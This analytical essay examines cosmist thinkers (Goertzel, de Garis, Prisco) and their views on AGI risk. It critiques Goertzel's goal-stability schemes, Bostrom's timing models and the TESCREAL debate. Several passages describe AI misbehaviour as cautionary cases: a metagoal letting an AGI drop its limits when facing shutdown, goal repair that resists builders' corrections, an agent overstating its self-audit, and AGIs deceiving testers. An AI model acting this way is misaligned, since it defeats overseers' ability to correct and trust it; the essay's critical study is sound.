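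Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove GOLEM steadfast if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He did not finish a proof, and *GOLEM* (Goertzel 2014) offered only an "informal but careful argument". He admitted that the Goal Evaluator was the hard part, because it would have to keep to the spirit of the original goals as the world changed.

The Predictor is another weak point, because the Tester can only check its predictions against the past, and a much cleverer program may act in unprecedented ways. GOLEM could also keep its goal unchanged and still take large risks in pursuing it. In an invented example, the current program leads to a future scoring 0.8 out of 1, while a cleverer candidate has a 90 percent chance of leading to one scoring 0.95 and a 10 percent chance of one scoring zero. The candidate's average is 0.855, so GOLEM would adopt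 it and accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster, unless the designers had given disasters a score far below zero.

Goertzel thought GOLEM would need too much computing power to build, and the search alone shows why. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs only 300 bits long, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and GOLEM would have to evaluate many possible futures for each one it considered. In a reply to a comment on his March post, Goertzel compared a rigorous version to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. He called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". He thought a GOLEM that searched by educated guesses might be practical, but he did not know what anyone could prove about it.

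He later moved away from fixed parts. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he wrote that a GOLEM whose Goal Evaluator never changed would be easier to prove safe, but he found it peculiar to bind an advanced mind forever to rules written by a much less advanced one. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a version that tests each update to its code, can undo it, and changes its top-level goals much more slowly than everything else. By the end of 2024 he thought that fixed parts would not work in an AGI at or above human level, because the adaptable parts would find ways around them and the AGI could bribe or negotiate with people to change the "unchangeable" code. De Garis had made much the same argument about putting a bomb in every artilect.

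### Goals that settle down

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) then proposed keeping an AGI's goals stable by giving it "metagoals", which are goals about how its other goals may change. His argument relies on fixed points.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged: f(x) = x. For example, the function f(x) = x/2 + 1 has its fixed point at 2. If we start at 10 and apply the function repeatedly, we get 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, and the distance from 2 halves each time. A contraction is a function that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some constant factor. In a space without gaps, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly leads there from any starting point.

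In Goertzel's model, the input is a probability distribution R over everything the AGI might be like during a period, including its goals, memory and code. A function F turns this into the distribution for the next period. At a fixed point, F(R) = R, the AGI may still learn and act unpredictably, but its overall pattern of behavior stays the same. The metagoal that is supposed to lead there is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

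Here G is the AGI's set of goals, N is a length of time and d measures how different two sets of goals are. Each change in the AGI's goals must be at most c times as large as the one before, where c is less than 1. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, the changes add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the AGI runs.

That much follows from the formula. Goertzel also argues that the metagoal would make F a contraction, at least on average, but he writes that he has only "roughly sketched" the proofs. Here he confuses two distances. The metagoal shrinks the difference between an AGI's goals now and its goals a little earlier, whereas a contraction must shrink the difference between any two AGIs. If one AGI settles on curing disease and another on making paperclips, both can obey the metagoal without becoming more alike. If F were a contraction, every AGI with this metagoal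 would end up in the same condition wherever it started, so it would not matter whether its builders had made it compassionate.

Random events cause another problem. Goertzel accepts that they would keep the changes from shrinking to zero, and expects a small, steady "tremor" instead. But nothing in the formula pulls the AGI back towards its original goals, so the changes can add up. After a thousand small changes of equal size in random directions, the AGI would typically be about 32 times the size of one change away from where it began. If the changes were all in the same direction, it would be a thousand times that size away.

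Goertzel lists seven ways in which his argument might fail, including rare extreme events and a metagoal that gradually loses its influence. The measure of distance might also leave out something important. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that shares every human value except boredom. A measure that counted boredom as one small item among hundreds would show hardly any change. Goertzel also considers letting the AGI revise the measure itself, provided each new measure is close to the old one by the old one's standard.

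### The first AGIs

Goertzel doesn't want an AGI's goals to stay the same forever, so he also proposed metagoals that let them change at a limited speed. He applied Schauder's theorem to these, which says that a continuous function from a convex, compact set to itself has a fixed point. A function is continuous if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A set of allowed states is convex if any mixture of two of them is also allowed, and compact if it is, roughly, limited in extent. Goertzel suggests that limits on the AGI's hardware would keep its possible states within such a set.

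The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the AGI will reach it. For example, when a disc rotates about its center, the center is a fixed point, but every other point keeps circling. The AGI would therefore have to search for a fixed point, for instance by simulating many altered versions of itself and rejecting those whose goals changed too much. Goertzel wrote that a mind with vast resources could do this, but that the first AGIs would very likely lack them. He guessed that a human-level AGI could often manage the simpler metagoal of making each change smaller than the last.

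He sounded less confident when he talked to Shapira in spring 2026. He had convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence could probably keep its goals, but had found no way to prove this for an AGI of barely human-level intelligence. To explain the difference, he imagined altering his own hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Someone clever enough could first simulate how the world would go after the change, but an ordinary person can't.

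This gap is serious because a superintelligence that keeps its goals will also keep any bad ones it picked up along the way. Shapira worried that the first versions might settle on something horrible for us. Goertzel (2020) had earlier considered an AGI whose goal includes improving the goal itself, which produces a series of goals, each replacing the last. He compared the series to successive drawings of a fractal snowflake, in which the first few look quite different but the hundredth is almost identical to the next. He thought goals far along in the series might hardly change, but he knew of no reason why goals close to ours wouldn't drift radically before then.

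Even a superintelligence would have trouble predicting a successor cleverer than itself. Goertzel answers that his metagoals would give the system a reason not to become too complicated to understand itself. That could slow it down, and a rival without such a metagoal might overtake it.

In practice, though, he favored a "hybrid" metagoal, which would loosen the limits on changing the AGI's goals if it had failed badly at them for a long time. If its survival or growth seemed impossible within the limits, the AGI could set them aside and modify itself more adventurously. An AGI that repeatedly failed to protect people could then stop trying, and an AGI facing shutdown could drop the limits when its owners most needed them.

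Goertzel told Shapira that MIRI had run into the same difficulty. He said its researchers wrote good papers about AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, but the theory was little help in understanding systems barely large enough to be generally intelligent. He compared this to genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to a problem and are easier to analyze as the population approaches infinity. Goertzel took the difficulty as a reason to experiment with early systems, though someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that engineers must get a powerful AI right the first time could take it as a reason not to build one.

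### A thousand changes

An early AGI that can't simulate the consequences of its changes will have to rely on imperfect checks. Suppose each change has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful and escaping detection. If the changes are independent, the chance that none of 1,000 changes does undetected harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a risk per change of about 0.001 percent, a hundred times smaller.

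*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk budget for the whole series of changes. The system can adopt a change without proof that it is an improvement, but only if the statistical evidence is strong enough to keep the risk within the budget. A stricter budget requires more testing and makes the system miss more good changes. The evidence also covers only the objective that the developers chose to measure, so an AGI could be certified as a better programmer while coming to care less about people.

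The 37 percent figure changes a great deal if the risk varies from step to step or the steps are not independent. An AGI might get better at checking as it improves. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and each step is 1 percent less risky than the one before, the chance of no harm in 1,000 steps is about 90 percent. The checks might also share a blind spot. If there is a 0.1 percent chance of a blind spot that lets every harmful change through, and no danger otherwise, the chance of no harm is at least 99.9 percent, but repeating the same check won't help if the blind spot exists. A harmful change could also damage the checker and let many others through.

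In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes a blind spot in "Max Botnick", the first agent his team made with OmegaClaw. A researcher asked Max to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. Max reported that five were inflated and that it had not noticed until a colleague called Kevin challenged it. It said it had stored the beliefs in separate contexts and never compared them, so it proposed regular audits that would run whether or not it suspected a problem.

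The numbers are uncertain, because Max later said that Kevin had caught only two of the seven. Goertzel also wrote in his post's subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but Max told him that the new audit code was not yet running in its continuous loop. The incident still supports Max's main point that an AGI can't correct a fault its checks never reveal, however strongly it values honesty.

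### Goals that grow back

In July 2026 Goertzel suggested that an AGI might survive imperfect checks if it could repair its goals. *Goals That Grow Back* asks what would happen if somebody deleted a goal from a mind. If a chatbot's instructions tell it to be honest, deleting that sentence may remove the goal. A person's honesty also depends on habits, memories and relationships, from which the deleted goal could grow back. Goertzel wants an AGI to "possess" its goals in this way, and his design stores each core value with the memories that taught it and rules for restoring it.

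This version corrects the main weakness of the 2024 formula because it measures how far the AGI is from its intended goals and pulls it back. To illustrate with the function x/2 + 1, suppose x is the distance from the intended goals, repair halves that distance between changes, and each new change adds at most 1. An AGI that starts at zero will never be more than 2 away from its goals. If repair removes only a tenth of the distance, the limit is 10, and without repair there is no limit. Goertzel therefore wants the AGI to refuse a change while it is still recovering from earlier ones, and to guarantee enough computing power for repair.

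A small experiment suggests that restoring a goal's wording may be much easier than restoring its influence on an AI agent's behavior. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers altered an agent's description of itself and then put the original back. The agent's behavior returned to normal more slowly than the description did. The result is preliminary because the experiment used a single family of models and a few hand-built tasks, but Goertzel's theory will have to pass tests of this kind. When he published the theory, he had not yet done the experiments he planned with OmegaClaw.

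A reader of his post objected that the system measures how far it has moved from its present goals but cannot tell damage from a justified correction. If its builders had given it a bad value and later tried to remove that value, the AGI might treat the correction as damage and restore the value. Good repair protects bad values as well as good ones, so it makes the builders' first choice of values even more important.

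### OmegaClaw and its clones

OmegaClaw now lets Goertzel's team watch a system rewrite itself. A user can suggest a better way for an agent to remember or reason, and the agent can change its own code during the conversation. Goertzel told Shapira that his team had to rein in and restart agents that disabled themselves or misread a user's instructions. At first the agents tested changes on themselves while running, but later each agent made a clone and tested the change there.

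Testing on a clone is a sensible precaution that will catch a change that makes the agent crash, but it is less likely to catch a slow loss of concern for people, which might appear only after months of work or when the agent gains more power. Goertzel also said that agents are much less interesting when cut off from the internet. A clone in a closed environment won't meet many of the situations that would test its values, but a dangerous clone with full internet access could do damage during the test.

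Studying only the self-modified versions that work would also be a mistake. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that edits its own code to get better at fixing software. Some of its edits were meant to keep it from exceeding the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Only 18 percent of these attempts produced a working version that was tested on at least 50 tasks, compared with 40 percent for other edits. All of those surviving versions reduced the problem, but when the researchers counted every attempt, they found no clear evidence that targeting the problem helped.

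Goertzel gives no such counts for OmegaClaw, so we can't tell how often its agents failed or how much the clones helped. Experiments with small agents could supply these numbers and measure how quickly a deleted goal returns. They can also expose mistakes in a theory before anyone relies on it, but they can't show what an AGI would do once it understood its tests and could gain by deceiving the people running them. Because OmegaClaw's agents still lacked their compassionate goal system, we can learn little from their failures about whether compassion survives self-modification.

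In August 2026, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposed a more systematic process for groups of OmegaClaw agents. The agents would add one new ability at a time, compare the new version with its parent, and adopt the change, set it aside or reject it. Some tests would stay hidden until the code was final, and people would decide which risks were acceptable. His team did not yet have the tests. Comparing each version only with its parent would also repeat the weakness of the 2024 metagoal, because a long series of small losses could pass unnoticed. The team would need to compare every version with the original as well.

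## Why explicit cosmists discount AI risk

Goertzel admits he can't show that the first AGIs would keep compassionate goals, but is trying to build one anyway. De Garis expects billions of deaths and still sides with the artilects. Giulio Prisco, who wrote most of the ten convictions in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, thinks everything will be fine.

A person can discount the danger of AGI by thinking that a disaster is unlikely, that it would be less terrible than others suppose, or that the alternatives are worse. These are all reasons, which other people can examine and then accept or reject. A career or a book read in childhood can also cause somebody to hold a belief, but it gives nobody else grounds to share it. Six explanations seem plausible, and they fit the three men very unevenly:

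| Explanation | Goertzel | De Garis | Prisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater minds would be worthy successors | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The universe favors mind and compassion | He hopes so | No | Yes |
| Humanity may destroy itself without AGI | Yes | No | Partly |
| Delay costs lives | Yes | No | No |
| Central control is a greater danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Career and money | Possibly | Possibly | Barely |

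### The will of the universe

Prisco comes closest to believing that the universe is on our side. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024), he backed the effective accelerationists' call to develop AI at full speed because he thought it reflected "the will of the universe".

The phrase has some physics behind it. A closed system drifts towards disorder, but living things stay orderly by taking in usable energy and giving off waste heat. According to a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, such pockets of order speed up the growth of disorder in the universe as a whole. In Prisco's analogy, a room would slowly become untidy by itself, but the universe puts a messy teenager in it to speed this up. He concludes that we should build extremely ordered systems and let them grow across space.

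Even if the physics is right, it gives no reason to expect kindness. A superintelligence that turned Earth into computers and then moved on to other planets would use up energy far faster than we do, so it would follow this cosmic will better than a peaceful civilization would. Prisco sees part of the problem and stops short of agreeing with Nick Land, a philosopher who inspired the accelerationists, because Land's "engine of history" is indifferent to suffering. Prisco argues that the universe can't be completely indifferent to us because we and our will are part of it. But being part of the universe doesn't protect us, just as it doesn't protect a skier who wants to live from an avalanche.

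Prisco (2015) had gone further in his talk *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, which suggested that advanced civilizations among the stars might be able to raise the dead and make love and compassion "key drivers" of the universe's evolution. Someone who took this seriously would have less to fear from AGI, because even extinction might not be final. Prisco offered no evidence that such civilizations exist.

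Goertzel raised a similar idea with Shapira, saying that a superintelligence might notice other superintelligences all around us that we are too stupid to see, and that this would completely change the question of rogue AIs. He called the idea fun to speculate about but did not base his case on it. De Garis expects no help from the universe. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagined artilects getting rid of the oxygen in the air because it was bad for their circuits.

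### "Everything will be fine"

Prisco's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (Mindplex, 2025), relies less on physics. He agrees that a superintelligence could destroy Earth, and says that the sudden extinction of "people like me" shouldn't happen. He also writes that "the alignment problem can't be solved", since nobody can impose their wishes on beings much cleverer than themselves. On this point he is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope that people will eventually build superintelligence safely.

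Prisco is calm about AI risk because he expects a superintelligence to want many different things. He argues that human values already include compassion for other creatures, and that a superintelligence's values should be broader than ours. This is a fair objection to the assumption that a superintelligence would care only about making paperclips. But it could have compassion for humans and still put other goals first, as people who care about animals sometimes destroy their habitats to build roads.

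Prisco also compares the risk to that of meeting a random shooter if he goes out tomorrow, which wouldn't keep him at home. But people go out because the chance of being shot is tiny, and he gives no reason to think the chance of extinction is nearly as small. He anticipates the objection that a shooter doesn't kill everyone and answers that one person with a synthetic plague could, which is true but doesn't make AGI any safer.

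In a comment under Goertzel's reply to the same book, Prisco agreed that the most important task is to raise our "mind children" well. He granted that a well-raised AGI might still become a psychopath, as a human child might, but added that the universe "will provide for both them and us". The comparison with children supports some hope of influencing an AGI without controlling it, but it doesn't justify his confidence, because a psychopathic AGI could endanger all of humanity and a psychopathic child usually doesn't.

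### Worthy successors

Prisco thinks something smarter will eventually replace today's humanity, and he regards our successors as his grandchildren. He takes this view from James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that Earth regulates itself like a living thing. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that digital life would cooperate with us while it needed us and then leave us behind. Prisco is more hopeful, because he expects future AIs to contain copies of human minds, so that people and machines conquer the universe together as one species.

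He says the question is whether we include our successors in our "circle of compassion". But including them doesn't tell us whether they will include us in theirs. Seeing AIs as our successors makes our replacement seem less bad, but it doesn't affect how likely a violent replacement is.

De Garis (2001) took the view to its limit in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He wrote, as his own view, that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and that never building one would be a greater tragedy than human extinction. By that valuation, a chance of about one in 10²⁶ of creating a single artilect would justify sacrificing all eight billion people now alive, and no finding about AI safety could realistically change that result.

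De Garis could not accept the conclusion himself, and called it monstrous "in human terms". Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of a June 2026 interview, describes him as still torn, and doubtful that people can keep control of self-improving machines. He therefore sometimes discounted the importance of disaster, but never its probability.

The successor view fits Goertzel less well, because he would accept successors but does not want them to come at humanity's expense. In his *Manifesto*, he prefers a joyful world without humans to a miserable one with them, but in the 2010 essay that IEET republished, he wanted the "good old fashioned human race" to continue for anyone who wished to belong to it.

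Cosmism can encourage the successor view, but people also reach it by other routes, without calling themselves cosmists. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our descendants and humans as aging parents who would fade away. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fear. Many effective accelerationists hope for something similar.

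### Bostrom's empty suns

Bostrom strongly wanted to fill the cosmos with minds but was not careless about AGI, so that desire alone does not make people careless. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens by describing suns that heat empty rooms while energy that could have supported worthwhile lives goes to waste.

He estimated the loss by assuming that our supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that computers around each one could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if we count only biological people, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

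Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If one billion of those years are usable, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. He therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

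The result depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which we have duties mainly to people who exist now or who will exist regardless of what we do. On this view speed matters much more, because people alive today may die of old age before the technology that could save them arrives.

### Goertzel's grandmother

Goertzel argues that delaying AGI would harm people alive today. In the IEET essay, he replied to the commenter who had compared his work to the Holocaust that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma". He reasoned that AGI will surely help to cure diseases and extend life.

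In his 2023 argument against a pause, Goertzel counted only deaths from aging. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year from all causes. If AGI would have saved all of them, a year's delay means that about 0.75 percent of the people now alive die. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If we also count everyone who might live over the next billion years, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough.

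So the cosmic argument favors caution, unlike the argument about grandmothers, which favors haste. This is awkward for Goertzel, whose philosophy is about the growth of mind throughout the universe. It is even more awkward for a cosmist who, like Prisco, expects science to bring back the dead. If the people who die during a delay can return later, the delay does them no permanent harm, but extinction would leave nobody on Earth to bring them back.

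Bostrom returned to the interests of living people in 2026. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and everyone then died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases their average life expectancy if

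(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once. On these assumptions, any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable.

This argument is about averages and ignores who gets the extra years. By the same calculation, it would be a slight improvement if 7.76 billion people died today and the other 240 million lived for 1,400 years each, which few people would agree to.

Bostrom does not recommend such a gamble when waiting would make superintelligence safer. In his next model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The risk from launching starts at p₀ and falls at the rate r as safety research progresses. The best delay is then

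t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, which gives people the 40 years he assumes. But so many of the world's people are young that the actual death rate is only about 0.75 percent. Suppose that the initial risk is 20 percent and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. With Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is about eight months. With the actual one, it is more than eleven years. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so the right answer lies between the two, but Bostrom's simplification considerably overstates the cost of waiting a few years.

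In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Goertzel could agree with much of this, though he would find it hard to pause at that stage if a dozen rivals had his open-source code. Bostrom also observes that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, which would give Goertzel's grandmother a stronger reason to hurry than his five-year-old daughter has.

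*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not retract the 2003 argument. When Bostrom posted the paper for online discussion, he explained that he had also planned to analyze timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but left this out to keep the text from growing even longer. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still called the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65. His reaction shows that people who care only about those now alive can also want to slow down, if they think the risk is high and safety research is making progress.

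### Would humanity destroy itself first?

Goertzel could accept Bostrom's older argument for minimizing existential risk and still want to build AGI quickly, because slowing down might increase that risk. In 2010 he suspected that unaided human minds could not cope with the technology they were unleashing, and that AGI was our best hope of surviving the century. He told Shapira that even without AGI we would face nanotechnology and advanced biological weapons, with "warlike people running major countries".

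This is a good kind of reason, because it compares one existential risk with another. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made the same comparison mathematically and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

But the comparison favors launching AGI sooner only if the other dangers are very large or safety research is very slow. Suppose launching AGI today would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, and another year of research would cut this to 9 percent. Waiting is a mistake only if the world has more than about a 1.1 percent chance of destroying itself during that year. At that annual risk, it would have about a two-in-three chance of destroying itself within a century. Goertzel has declined to estimate that danger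 numerically.

The argument also assumes that AGI would remove the other dangers, but AGI might instead help someone design the plague that Prisco fears. Prisco thinks a superintelligence could detect and detain such a person in time. That is possible, but only if the superintelligence is powerful and on our side, and this argument can't show that it will be on our side.

De Garis has no use for the argument, because the gigadeath war he predicts happens only if people try to build artilects. If survival mattered most to him, he would side with the Terrans, who oppose building them.

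### Who are "the authorities"?

In his Mindplex review, Prisco asks which "authorities" would decide what Yudkowsky and Soares's ban forbids, and he doubts that they would be wise or honest. He predicts that outlaws would continue the research anyway, and thinks one very clever person might make a breakthrough with a single chip or none at all.

These are serious objections to a ban, but they don't make AGI less dangerous. If one person with an ordinary computer could make the decisive discovery, we should worry more, because no government or company could keep it from a careless person. Prisco would have a superintelligence find and detain people before they commit a crime. No government has ever had that much power over its citizens, and he has already said that we could not control the superintelligence.

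In 2024 Prisco was less careful to keep the two questions apart, writing that politicians and the media want people to be afraid of AI "just to control us better and steal more money from us". Some of them may well exploit people's fears, as politicians have exploited the fear of crime. But we measure crime by counting burglaries, whatever politicians gain from talking about it, and the risk from AI should likewise be assessed separately from their motives.

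Goertzel's version of this argument is stronger because the presidents and companies he distrusts could themselves cause a catastrophe with an early AGI. This risk is a reason to compete with them, but it justifies hurrying only if his own project is likely to succeed and to be safer than theirs. De Garis did not share the fear of public control, and he wanted humanity to have the chance to stop the artilects before they existed.

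### Careers and a one-dollar book

Goertzel's companies, tokens and reputation depend on AGI being worth building. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists "glory, profit, influence" among the private reasons a person might have for hurrying. Such motives could easily affect how critically a builder examines arguments for going ahead, though they have no bearing on whether AGI is safe.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, begin their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares by acknowledging that critics expect their own work to "destroy the world". They defend that work without appealing to cosmism. Their example suggests that having an AI company to defend may predict a person's view of the danger at least as well as cosmism does, though people may also start AI companies because they already think AI is safe.

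Goertzel says that curiosity drove his interest in AI at first and that he became convinced only later that humanity might need AGI to survive. He told Shapira that around 1973 or 1974, when he was a small boy, he paid about a dollar for a used copy of *The Prometheus Project*. In this 1968 book, the physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people and a cure for aging within a few decades. In his teens, Goertzel tried to program AI on a home computer.

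So neither the fear of self-destruction nor money can have first drawn him to AGI. The argument about self-destruction may still be good, because people often find sound reasons for what they already wanted to do. But someone who has wanted to build thinking machines since childhood should be especially suspicious of an argument that he must build them.

Career explains much less about the other two. De Garis had a great deal at stake. In 2008 he was directing a four-year, 3-million-renminbi project in China to build an artificial brain, and he wanted people to remember him as the "father of the artificial brain". Yet he warned the public about his field more loudly than almost any of his colleagues. Prisco, the most confident of the three, trained as a physicist, worked in aerospace, consulting and journalism, and has never built an AGI. He writes for *Mindplex*, a magazine linked to SingularityNET,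 but his cosmism is much older than the magazine.

### Cosmists who worry

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher, shows that a person can take cosmist hopes seriously and be alarmed by AI. He has surveyed ways technology might fulfil Fedorov's hope of raising the dead, and with David Denkenberger he has classified the many ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. He also wrote the paper on human uploads that criticized Goertzel's AI Nanny. His two interests fit together because, if resurrecting everyone who has died depends on a future superintelligence, a hostile one would ruin the prospects of the dead as well as the living.

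Yudkowsky has not called himself a cosmist, but his case is even more telling because he changed his mind. In his Mindplex review, Prisco recalls that the young Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible and wrote that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are". Prisco says he prefers this original Yudkowsky. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still hoped that life from Earth would "fill the stars with fun and wonder". Yudkowsky kept his cosmic ambition but changed his view of how machines acquire goals.

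People can also share Goertzel's optimism without his cosmism. In January 2026 he joined Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, and the AI developer Peter Voss for a discussion that Kurzweil opened. In *Human AI*, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of collapsing "possibility into inevitability". Goertzel has made the same complaint since 2010, and it is as much an argument of their old circle as a cosmist one.

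Three famous cosmists are far too few to show how cosmism affects people's judgment. Even if half of all cosmists expected AGI to lead to catastrophe, a random sample of three would include at most one such person half the time, and these three include one, de Garis. They also aren't a random sample. Goertzel is a friend of de Garis and wrote the *Manifesto* with Prisco's help, so their opinions are not independent, and all three are known largely because they promote bold ideas about the future. Cosmists who come to fear AGI may also stop calling themselves cosmists, in which case even a large survey of cosmists would miss them.

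## 2023–2026: whether cosmism belongs with existential-risk thought

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the term "TESCREAL", which they used to group Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the same movement. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, because far more people may live then than are alive today.

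Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres (2026) writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* of being an active member, from 2009 to 2019, of the movement that both now criticize. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics for that magazine. Their full argument, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

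### The case for a bundle

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain how AGI became an important goal in AI research. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about their paper, traces the motive behind it to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and often judged people by their supposed intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that the same prejudices are still widespread among people who build AGI, and that they talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability for the harm their systems do.

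They argue that the seven ideologies belong together because several of them share people, institutions and aims. Globaia's digest of the paper lists Bostrom under four of the seven, and Yudkowsky and his institute under three each, counting the institute's earlier name.

Cosmism is the only one of the seven ideologies in the digest that shares no people or organizations with the others. The digest lists one cosmist, Goertzel, and two cosmist organizations, SingularityNET and the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute.

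These lists make cosmism look more isolated than it was. The digest's own text describes Goertzel as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, and Yudkowsky's institute once paid programmers to work on Goertzel's OpenCog project. Vitalik Buterin, whom the digest describes as a top donor to the institute, is a newer link. Goertzel has said that he is closer to Buterin's d/acc than to e/acc.

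Gebru and Torres are interested in Goertzel mainly because he popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" and helped produce the first book on the subject. They document that he wanted to create "transhuman AGI", described in the digest as "not a tool, but a successor". That description oversimplifies Goertzel's view. He wants such minds to exist, but he also wants people to be free to remain human and live alongside them.

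It would be a fair description of de Garis, who doesn't appear in the digest. The digest dates cosmism from Goertzel's *Manifesto* of 2010, but de Garis had been writing about "Cosmists" since 1989. Gebru and Torres object most to the belief that greater intelligence makes a being worth more. De Garis would also have been the best example of that belief, since he valued a single artilect far above the whole human race.

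### How much does eugenics explain?

The evidence for a link with eugenics is much stronger for some parts of the bundle than others. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also note that Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children, among the existential risks in a 2002 paper.

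Globaia's digest contains no comparable evidence for cosmism. Goertzel belonged to the Extropians' mailing list, but that doesn't show he agreed with everything written on it. Cosmism also has an older source in Fedorov, who died in 1903, half a century before Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism". Fedorov hoped to raise the dead, including people whom a eugenicist would have kept from being born.

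Even where the link is strong, an idea's ancestry can't show that it is false. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, uses the same method against Gebru and Torres, tracing their attacks on "millenarian" thinking, the expectation of a final catastrophe or paradise, to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If a dubious origin could refute an idea, both sides' arguments would fail. The history of eugenics is a good reason to check whether people in these movements still treat intelligence as a measure of human worth, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill us.

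### Doomers and accelerationists

Gebru and Torres go further by linking the people who fear AGI, often called "doomers", to the people who want to build it as fast as possible. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in June 2023, Torres traces both groups to the TESCREAL ideologies. Torres later compared effective altruism with effective accelerationism and concluded, in a passage quoted on DAIR's page, that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical".

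On this view, both sides expect a superintelligence to decide humanity's fate and believe a good one could bring something like paradise. The doomers differ only in thinking that the first attempt will probably go wrong. Gebru has compared the dispute to a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman took up the idea in January 2024, arguing in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that the debate seems esoteric, "if not entirely insane", to anyone who doesn't know about TESCREAL.

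In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) said the attack raised tensions between doomers and accelerationists, but reported that Torres regards their divisions as "ultimately familial".

Cosmism and existential-risk thought can belong to the same group even though their supporters disagree bitterly. Catholics and Protestants killed one another for generations, but both remained Christian. Calling cosmism and existential-risk thought one movement, however, suggests more than that they are related, because members of a movement normally work towards the same end.

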